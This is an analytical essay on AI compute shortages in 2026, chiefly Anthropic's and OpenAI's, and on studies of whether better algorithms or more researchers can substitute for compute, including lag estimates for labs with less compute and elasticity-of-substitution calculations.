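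Yet Anthropic told investors that it had always operated in an environment where "customer demand exceeds available compute", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports. The shortage in 2026 arose largely because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It ordered much of what it used in early 2026 between late 2024 and early 2025, when it was a much smaller company that could afford less and dared to order less. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was $376 million.

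Anthropic's customers bore more of the compute shortage than they had to. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute. Of that, $2.4 billion (27 per cent) went on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free use. At least 66 per cent went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic could have avoided many of the outages by moving chips from research to inference, but it chose to protect work on its next models. At Alibaba, by contrast, Justin Lin said that meeting customers' demands took up most of the team's resources. Anthropic was short of compute too, but it had enough to give its next models priority.

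By the third quarter, chips may no longer have been the only limit on Anthropic's sales. Revenue rose by 47 per cent while spending on compute rose by 77 per cent. If customers had been waiting for every new chip, revenue would probably have kept up better, even allowing for the higher prices. thezvi points to customers' dislike of several Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI. Companies had also begun to watch their spending on AI more closely.

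Many users were still running into limits, though. The technology analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Google's Gemini. The survey also counted limits set by customers' own plans, which some could have raised by paying more, so it overstates the shortage of chips. But Claude's users probably wouldn't have run into limits so much more often if Anthropic had had plenty of capacity.

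### What OpenAI's leaders say

OpenAI's executives have described similar shortages. When the company released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman said it was out of GPUs and would add tens of thousands the following week, then offer the model to subscribers on a cheaper plan. In spring 2026 Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told the Wall Street Journal that she spent much of her time looking for computing capacity that OpenAI could use soon. She said the company had to decide which projects to shelve.

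Friar's job is to raise money, and investors are more likely to provide it if they believe every new chip already has a customer. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Brown, too, made his strongest statement weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus. He said in September that computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress".

Their companies' actions are more convincing. OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app, in April, partly to free chips for programming and business products. It might have kept Sora if the app had been more profitable, so a chip shortage may not fully explain the closure, but a company with idle chips would have had less reason to give up a well-known product. The growth in OpenAI's traffic also supports Friar. Customers of its programming interface used 15 billion tokens a minute at the end of March, up from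 6 billion in October.

Market prices, which no single company sets, support the same conclusion. The spot price of renting a Blackwell chip for an hour rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in the two months to April 2026. Later in the year, SemiAnalysis found that renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost 60 per cent more than it had a year before. The H100 dates from 2022, and older chips normally get cheaper as better ones appear.

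Some of this demand may be precautionary. Companies have signed contracts for more capacity than they need because they fear they won't be able to get it later. These orders push prices up just as real use does, and they could disappear quickly if buyers became more confident about supply.

### Why supply responds slowly

Higher prices encourage suppliers to expand, but accelerators depend on several industries, and each needs time to add capacity. Chip manufacturing is probably the slowest. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, but he expected this to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

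The processor must then be joined to its high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that Nvidia would need about 595,000 packaged wafers in 2026, about 60 per cent of world demand. Companies buying accelerators from other designers would compete for the remaining 40 per cent.

Most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2026 was committed to buyers before the year began. Micron, one of the three main HBM makers, said in December 2025 that it had already agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply. When Anthropic's demand tripled that winter, Anthropic could not get more memory made at short notice and could only look for chips that others had already ordered.

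Finished chips also need electricity and a building. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and hoped to double that in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. To reach that capacity sooner, it began to consider 200 MW sites, which were smaller than it had wanted, and later sites as small as 50 MW, with batteries and natural gas to supplement the grid. Providing 3.5 GW would take 70 sites of 50 MW. Small sites may suit inference, but a large training run needs many chips in one place.

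Labour is also short. TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner, was building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York when it had to compete for electricians with the builders of the Buffalo Bills' new American football stadium. It asked the local union for electricians from other regions. This made the project more expensive, but the extra money helped because electricians can travel.

Anthropic's access to compute also depends on its suppliers' credit. By September it had committed to spending about $895 billion on compute through 2045. About $214 billion of that depends on conditions, such as whether a supplier can find financing, or falls under contracts that a party can terminate. The cloud company Lambda has already missed a deadline for leasing a building, so Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with it. Up to $44.6 billion with another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing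 that Nscale had not found by 19 November. That week Nvidia said it would be selective in supporting such companies, and unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest, yielded around 15 per cent.

Anthropic has responded by buying chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom and installing them in rented buildings. This lets it use its own cash where its suppliers lack credit, but it still has to wait for the chips.

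## Can better algorithms replace compute? Three studies

Anthropic had more than $100 billion in hand in 2026 and still had to wait for chips. A lab short of chips can try to get more out of the ones it has, as DeepSeek did with designs that need less compute. A developer with a twentieth of a rival's compute would match that rival if its methods were 20 times as efficient. Three studies help to judge how realistic that is by examining how much compute contributes to a model's performance, where past efficiency gains came from, and how much compute researchers needed to achieve them.

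### Explaining the scores of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading developers owe their results to proprietary methods or simply to larger training runs. The three MIT researchers collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and an estimate of training compute from a standard approximation:

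training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

They then used a regression, a statistical method that splits differences in an outcome among several possible causes. Theirs explains a model's score by its compute, the period in which it came out, its developer, and a remainder specific to the model:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

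Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, a scale on which each point counts for more as the score approaches 100 per cent. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which lifts a score from 50 to 69 per cent, or from 90 to 95 per cent.

The other effects can be converted into compute. Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023) with the same compute and developer:

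10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5

The average developer needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score in late 2024 than in early 2023. Differences between developers were larger. The regression puts DeepSeek at 2.3 times the efficiency of a typical small developer, and Microsoft and Nvidia at about 61 times. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

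But compute grew much more than efficiency. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 per cent. The best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 per cent with an estimated 5,000 times as much training compute. The study divides the improvement as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared by all developers | +0.7 |
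| Methods specific to the developer | +0.3 |
| Remainder specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Better shared methods alone would have raised Llama 2's score from 30 to about 47 per cent, and more compute alone to about 89 per cent. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute. They conclude that developers without better access to compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier.

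This percentage applies only to the top models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and nearly half remains unexplained. Efficiency also matters more at lower performance levels. The compute a major developer needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period.

Some of that efficiency came from other models. The researchers list teacher models among the possible reasons for a developer's advantage, and their compute figures do not include training the teacher. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the 50-fold decline, by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. Microsoft's Phi models learned largely from text that other models had written. The two developers that look most efficient therefore used a lot of compute that the study does not count, and neither was short of chips.

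The data also end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. When the researchers added ten such models, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training, so training compute's share may have fallen further since then.

### Compute figures that look too high

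The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size of closed models. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need more than three years to do that much computation, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when clusters of that size were less than a year old. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which would still be by far the largest part of the improvement.

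The figure for DeepSeek-V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is also too high. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, so each H800 would have needed to perform more than 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, over three times its peak speed with 8-bit numbers. The study's formula gives this figure when applied to all 671 billion of V3's weights and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But V3 uses only 37 billion weights for each token, so the correct result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one-eighteenth as much.

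This matters because the researchers repeated their analysis without LifeArchitect.ai's estimates to check that compute was still the largest factor. In that check, V3 scores highest, at 73.2 per cent. Its log-odds exceed Llama 2's by 1.8, and the study attributes 1.5 of that to compute. With the corrected figure, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2, which accounts for about 0.5. Better methods and data would then explain roughly three-quarters of the improvement. This calculation is rough because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the sample would also change β.

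The study's conclusion about the most capable models probably holds, because GPT-4.5 scored well above V3 and OpenAI almost certainly used far more compute for it. But the data are too uncertain to support a figure as precise as 80 to 90 per cent. V3 also shows that a developer with few chips can overtake an older frontier model mainly through better methods and data.

### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

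A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible.

The researchers started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. Most of the modern components they tested each reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements, including the switch from the older LSTM design to Transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The total stayed below 100-fold even with published estimates for techniques they had not tested.

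To find the missing gains, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and 1.9 is the part that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so Transformers improve faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the Transformer's advantage:

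LSTM compute ÷ Transformer compute ∝ (Transformer compute)^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1)

The exponent on the right is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. An invention that cuts the compute a small lab needs by a factor of 10 can therefore cut a large lab's by a factor of several hundred.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. They estimated that at that scale, the switch to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes by 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The savings from the first two changes depend on scale, and they make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The researchers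 conclude that large developers have gained more from better algorithms than small ones.

How much less a smaller developer gains depends on how far its compute budget falls below the frontier developer's. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a budget within reach of almost any university, the gain over the whole period may be only 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. For a developer with a twentieth of the 2023 frontier budget, the formula above gives a gain about 3.2 times smaller than the frontier developer's, but still 1.9-fold a year. Academic researchers are therefore at a serious disadvantage, while a company like DeepSeek is at only a mild one.

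The main weakness is the extrapolation to the 2023 compute budget, which is at least 10,000 times larger than the compute used in any of the runs. The final experiments took three days on eight chips from 2017. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The abstract of the conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930, twice the current figure.

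The study also did not test better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), a small-scale experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and Han, compared model designs and public datasets from 2019 with those of the mid-2020s and found that most of the improvement came from the data. Ho takes a similar view in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion.

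If data is that important, money can replace some compute, because a developer can pay people to write, label and filter training material. DeepSeek reportedly could not afford some data labelling. Paying for it would have raised the company's efficiency without any extra chips.

### How much compute a discovery takes

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied the computing resources needed to find better methods. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted how fast the hardware was.

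The innovations often required very little compute. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could do this in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations required almost no compute, because they carry out the same arithmetic more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still required many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a way of dividing a training job among chips, required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

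Barnett also found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s. The same was true with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He inferred that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already have enough chips.

Barnett's figures understate how much compute research takes. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and other researchers often did the large-scale tests later. The sample excludes post-training methods and anything closed labs kept secret. Half of the innovations may also account for much less than half of the progress, since Barnett did not measure how much compute each one saved. On the other hand, most of the researchers had no reason to save compute and could probably have used less.

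The compute used for an innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly a month on a cluster of that size. DeepSeek reportedly had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s in May 2026. It could run 20 of these projects at once, but only if it stopped training and serving its own models. Export controls might therefore reduce the number of projects a lab can try, even if they leave each project possible.

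### Would a shortage of chips slow better methods?

Barnett expects limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress only a little, while Gundlach and colleagues think they could slow it substantially. They disagree partly because Barnett counted the compute needed to show that an idea works, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much compute an idea saves at different scales. An idea can take little compute to discover but deliver its full savings only in a very large training run.

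The Transformer fits both accounts. It cost little to invent, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it is the largest source of savings. They put its advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, so even a lab with modest hardware would have noticed it.

The balance between model size and training text is a better example for their side. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for it that gave too much weight to size, partly because they had tested small models. DeepMind corrected the rule two years later with larger experiments. Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab that can run only small experiments will sometimes choose the wrong method.

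It can avoid many of these mistakes if someone else publishes the results of larger tests. Anyone who read DeepMind's paper could use its correction, including labs in China. Barnett's inference about export controls is therefore fairly convincing for a follower that can learn from published work. It is weaker for a lab that wants to lead, and for methods that American companies keep secret.

Even if Barnett is right, export controls could keep Chinese developers behind, because the leader keeps its compute advantage when everyone's methods improve equally. His claim is about the pace of innovation, so it does not contradict Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute largely determines who has the best model.

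The way Mertens and colleagues divide the credit is harder to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' results. Mertens and colleagues count the improvement from a larger training run as the effect of compute. Gundlach and colleagues credit part of that improvement to the algorithm, because Transformers make good use of a larger run. Nearly every model in the sample of 809 is a Transformer, so the regression cannot separate the algorithm's contribution from that of compute.

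The regression also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the return to compute had changed over time and found no clear sign that it had. However, they also report separate results for large and small models from major developers. Converted in the same way as before, these results imply that shared progress cut the compute needed by a factor of about 50 for the large models and less than 2 for the small ones. Each group has only 61 models, so these figures are very uncertain, but the difference is in the direction Gundlach and colleagues would expect.

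### Three times a year or sixty

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher and Barnett both work at MIRI, which studies how governments could restrain AI development.

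Scher distinguishes catching up from advancing the frontier. Catching up means matching an existing model's capabilities with less compute. Advancing the frontier means using better methods to reach a level of capability that no model has reached. Catching up can be much faster because a follower knows the goal is attainable, may know how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs.

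Scher measured catching up by dividing the Artificial Analysis index, an average of ten tests, into levels. For each level, he tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach it and how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Declines at individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few unusual models had a large influence. When Scher excluded Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models a critic had singled out, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold.

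He also checked the result on two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better with about a tenth of the training compute. This is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction in compute per year. Part of the saving came from distillation, since Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of larger ones. The newer model also produces long chains of reasoning, so it uses more compute for each answer.

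The main estimates measure different things:

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared methods, 2023 to early 2025 | About 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

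Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain over the 1.6 years between the midpoints of their first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the 4-fold a year that Dario Amodei guessed in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against reading much into such agreement, because some of the numbers near 3 or 4 describe the cost of training and others the cost of running a finished model.

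Ho is sceptical of his own 2024 result too. That study assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of growth could therefore be up to nine times slower than it estimated. Ho's newer guess of 10-fold a year is much higher mainly because it includes post-training. A rate of 3-fold a year is a cautious choice for a developer that must rely on better pre-training methods. A developer that can also distil the leader's models may catch up several times faster.

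### From a compute ratio to a lag

These rates make it possible to estimate how far a developer with less compute will trail the leader. Suppose the leader trains a model today with R times as much compute as the follower has. The follower's compute grows by a factor of g each year, as fast as the leader's, so R stays the same. Better methods reduce the compute needed to match today's model by a factor of a each year. After L years, the follower has g^L times as much compute and needs a^L times less. It draws level with today's model when the two factors together make up for the ratio:

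(g × a)^L = R

Taking logarithms gives the lag:

L = ln R ÷ ln(g × a)

Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute of notable models, so 5 is a reasonable round number for the leaders. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek worked with about one-twentieth of American compute. With R = 20, g = 5 and a = 3:

L = ln 20 ÷ ln 15 = 3.00 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 1.1 years

This is within the range of Liang's own estimates. The leader keeps improving during that time, so the follower remains 1.1 years behind.

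If the follower cannot get any more chips, it has only better methods to rely on. Matching today's model then takes much longer:

ln 20 ÷ ln 3 = 3.00 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 2.7 years

A larger ratio also lengthens the lag. If the leader has 50 times the follower's compute, the lag is ln 50 ÷ ln 15, or 1.4 years. With other rates of efficiency gain, the results in years are:

| Yearly efficiency gain | R = 20, compute growing | R = 50, compute growing | R = 20, compute constant |
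|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 10-fold | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 60-fold | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The lag increases slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. At a 3-fold gain, each doubling of R adds about three months, so a developer that has to pay double for its chips falls about three months further behind. That may be acceptable to a company that is content to follow. A short lag is also weak evidence that compute is unimportant, since a follower can have a twentieth of the leader's compute and still be only about a year behind.

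A complete halt in the follower's chip supply delays it much more. If the leader's compute grows fivefold in a year and the follower's does not grow at all, R rises from 20 to 100. With a 3-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the follower needs 4.2 years instead of 2.7 to match the leader's next model. Each further year without new chips adds about a year and a half to that time.

All these results assume that effective compute alone determines how good a model is, that both growth rates stay the same for years, and that the follower starts with methods as good as the leader's. In 2024 Liang thought the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute for the same result. If that were still true, a ratio of 20 would be equivalent to a ratio of 80, and the lag would be 1.6 years.

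Gundlach and colleagues' findings also cast doubt on the assumption that *a* does not depend on the follower's own compute. If many gains appear only at larger scales, a developer with a fixed number of chips will improve more slowly than the general rate, and the 2.7-year estimate is too optimistic. Distillation helps the follower improve faster for as long as it can get the leader's outputs.

R is also hard to estimate because it compares the compute used in two training runs, while outsiders usually estimate how many chips each company owns. Suppose the leader has 20 times as many chips as the follower but uses a tenth of them for one run, while the follower uses half of its own. The leader's run then has only four times as much compute, and the follower lags by only about six months. However, the follower has fewer chips left for experiments and customers, which could slow its next model.

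## Can more researchers replace compute? The study by Whitfill and Wu

A lab short of chips for experiments could try to compensate with more researchers, who might have better ideas or choose their experiments so carefully that they need fewer. Liang Wenfeng is apparently sceptical, since he reportedly blames Chinese researchers' lack of experience on a lack of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace compute at four leading labs. They got opposite answers from the same data, depending on what they counted as compute.

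### What researchers use compute for

Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use compute to test ideas before the final training run, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. A lab that mostly follows others still has to do much of this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, even though they can read about other developers' methods. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

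Small experiments can mislead. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson treats whether their results carry over to large models as a central question for the future speed of AI research. A talented team can achieve a lot with few chips if small tests reliably predict large runs. Otherwise, somebody eventually has to pay for a large test, however good the idea is.

### A formula for substitution

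Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. Whitfill and Wu use a common one, with a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

R is the resulting research effort, K is research compute, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. That is about six times as much if σ is 2.58 and 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

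If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is above one, they are substitutes, and enough of either can make up for a lack of the other. If it is below one, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The companies were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The method assumes that a lab moves towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and that the strength of its reaction reveals the elasticity:

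ln(compute ÷ researchers) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and the labs responded by using far more compute per researcher. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, which would make researchers a good substitute for chips.

But the models also grew. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve, the same amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments every year. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this formula, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version,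 adding researchers without adding experiments achieves almost nothing.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and a lab triples its spending on compute per researcher. Each researcher then has 30 times as much compute. A tenfold fall in price has led to a 30-fold rise in use, so the two inputs look like substitutes:

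σ = ln 30 ÷ ln 10 ≈ 1.5

Now suppose the lab's models have become 100 times as large, measured in training compute. An experiment of the same relative size costs ten times as much as before, and each researcher can run only 0.3 times as many. The lab is spending more on something that has become dearer, which suggests that it cannot easily do without it:

σ = ln 0.3 ÷ ln 0.1 ≈ 0.5

Whitfill and Wu see points in favour of each version. The data for raw compute are better. But adding training compute to the regression completely changes the elasticity, which should not happen if the raw compute version is correct.

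### Why the result is inconclusive

The data contain a lot of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements where they could, but estimated many from job adverts and salary websites. Their headcounts include staff who do no research. The biggest problem is research compute, which labs rarely disclose. According to a press report, OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

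This assumption undermines the second result in particular. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression. The estimated elasticity would therefore tend to be near zero even if the labs' headcounts had varied at random.

The ratio is doubtful too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as final training runs. The two ratios may be based on different definitions of training. An error in the ratio would affect the elasticity only if the error changed over the years.

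The first result is also less solid than it looks. The elasticity falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below one means that researchers and compute are complements. The labs may also have bought more compute for reasons other than its price, since larger models turned out to be better and investors gave the labs the money to build them.

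An older study suggests a value between the two. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) compared 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021 and found elasticities tightly clustered around one. But its method uses an approximation that is accurate only near one, and the models were far smaller than those of 2026.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, called Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Apart from the quality of the data, the group considers it unclear whether larger models require more compute for experiments, the assumption that separates the two versions. The best test would be for a lab to give its teams random amounts of staff and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people,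 twice the compute, or both.

### A lab with a twentieth of the compute

The uncertainty has enormous practical consequences. Suppose a lab gives equal weight to researchers and compute, and set its original staff, compute and output to one. Then its compute falls to a twentieth. At an elasticity of 2.58, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.612, and the lab restores its output when:

½ × (1/20)^0.612 + ½ × L^0.612 = 1

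The solution is L ≈ 2.7, so the lab needs 2.7 times as many researchers as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, and the formula becomes:

R = 1 ÷ (10 + 1/(2L))

With its original staff, the lab produces 9.5 per cent of its former output. Hiring shrinks the term 1/(2L) but not the 10, so output can never exceed a tenth of its former level.

Small differences matter a great deal just below one. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an example with an elasticity of about 0.83 lets unlimited AI labour speed up progress in software roughly 30-fold while compute stays fixed. At 0.5, the same formula with equal weights allows only a doubling. For the lab with a twentieth of its compute, the results are:

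| Elasticity | Output with the same staff | Staff needed to restore output | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 41% | 2.7 times as many | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute |
| 1.49 | 32% | 4.4 times | The same, 2020 onwards |
| 1 | 22% | 20 times | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| 0.89 | 20% | About 110 times | Whitfill and Wu, different compute prices |
| 0.83 | 18% | About 5,400 times | Forethought |
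| 0.5 | 9.5% | Impossible | Illustration |
| 0 | 5% | Impossible | Close to Whitfill and Wu's result for near-frontier experiments |

Equal weights probably overstate how much researchers contribute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that leading labs spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on compute. At an elasticity of one, an input's weight equals its share of spending, so the lab would need 400 times as many researchers instead of 20 times as many.

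Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". This allows a rough check of the study's estimates. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, ten times as much compute raises output 2.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 4.6-fold at one and 6.2-fold at 2.58. A five-fold gain fits an elasticity slightly above one. The five-fold figure is one person's casual guess, but it fits neither of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates well.

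The last row of the table is also less bad for a follower than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu measure experiments against the size of the lab's own models. A lab that has a twentieth of a rival's compute and trains its models with a twentieth of the compute can run as many near-frontier experiments as the rival. Its researchers stay fully occupied, but they work on smaller models. This may partly explain how DeepSeek developed important methods with few chips. The compute shortage hurts more when such a lab tries to build models as large as the leader's, or when methods that work at its own scale fail at a larger one.

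### Hiring the researchers

If the elasticity is 2.58, a follower would need 2.7 times as many researchers, which is manageable. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so this is about a year's growth. At an elasticity of one, it would need 20 times as many, which would take more than three years at 2.5-fold a year. But its rivals are hiring too, and it would have to grow faster than they do. The world's stock of AI computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year over a similar period, so the leading labs have been adding people and chips together. Their growth therefore doesn't show that one can replace the other on a large scale.

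Whitfill and Wu also treat every worker as equally productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly doubts that any number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. To make up for missing chips, a lab therefore has to find people as good as those it already has, and Meta's 2025 pay offers suggest how expensive they can be.

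China appears to have many capable researchers. Liang had an incentive to praise them to investors, but DeepSeek's published work partly supports him. It is less clear whether a lab with few chips can keep its best people. Noam Shazeer left Google soon after it cut his team's compute, while Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, took charge of the language model at Tencent, which had far fewer chips. These two cases are weak evidence about most researchers, who have less bargaining power, but they suggest that access to compute attracts researchers and that a company without enough of it can sometimes compete by offering responsibility.

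A lab that is short of chips can also get less out of the researchers it has. When experiments have to wait for chips, each new researcher makes the queue longer. The lab can move people to work that needs little compute, such as preparing data or making software run faster, as DeepSeek has done. At some point this work runs out or becomes less valuable than the experiments it replaces.

### When AI systems do the research

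AI systems have begun to do some of the researchers' work, and they need chips themselves. Whitfill and Wu describe the supply of AI labour like this:

AI researchers = inference compute × algorithmic efficiency ÷ compute needed to run one

If AI systems did all the research, a lab with a twentieth of another lab's compute and equally good software could run a twentieth as many experiments and AI researchers. Both inputs in the production function would fall by the same factor, and so would output, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. The lab could move chips between experiments and AI researchers, but it would no longer have human researchers to make up for its lack of chips.

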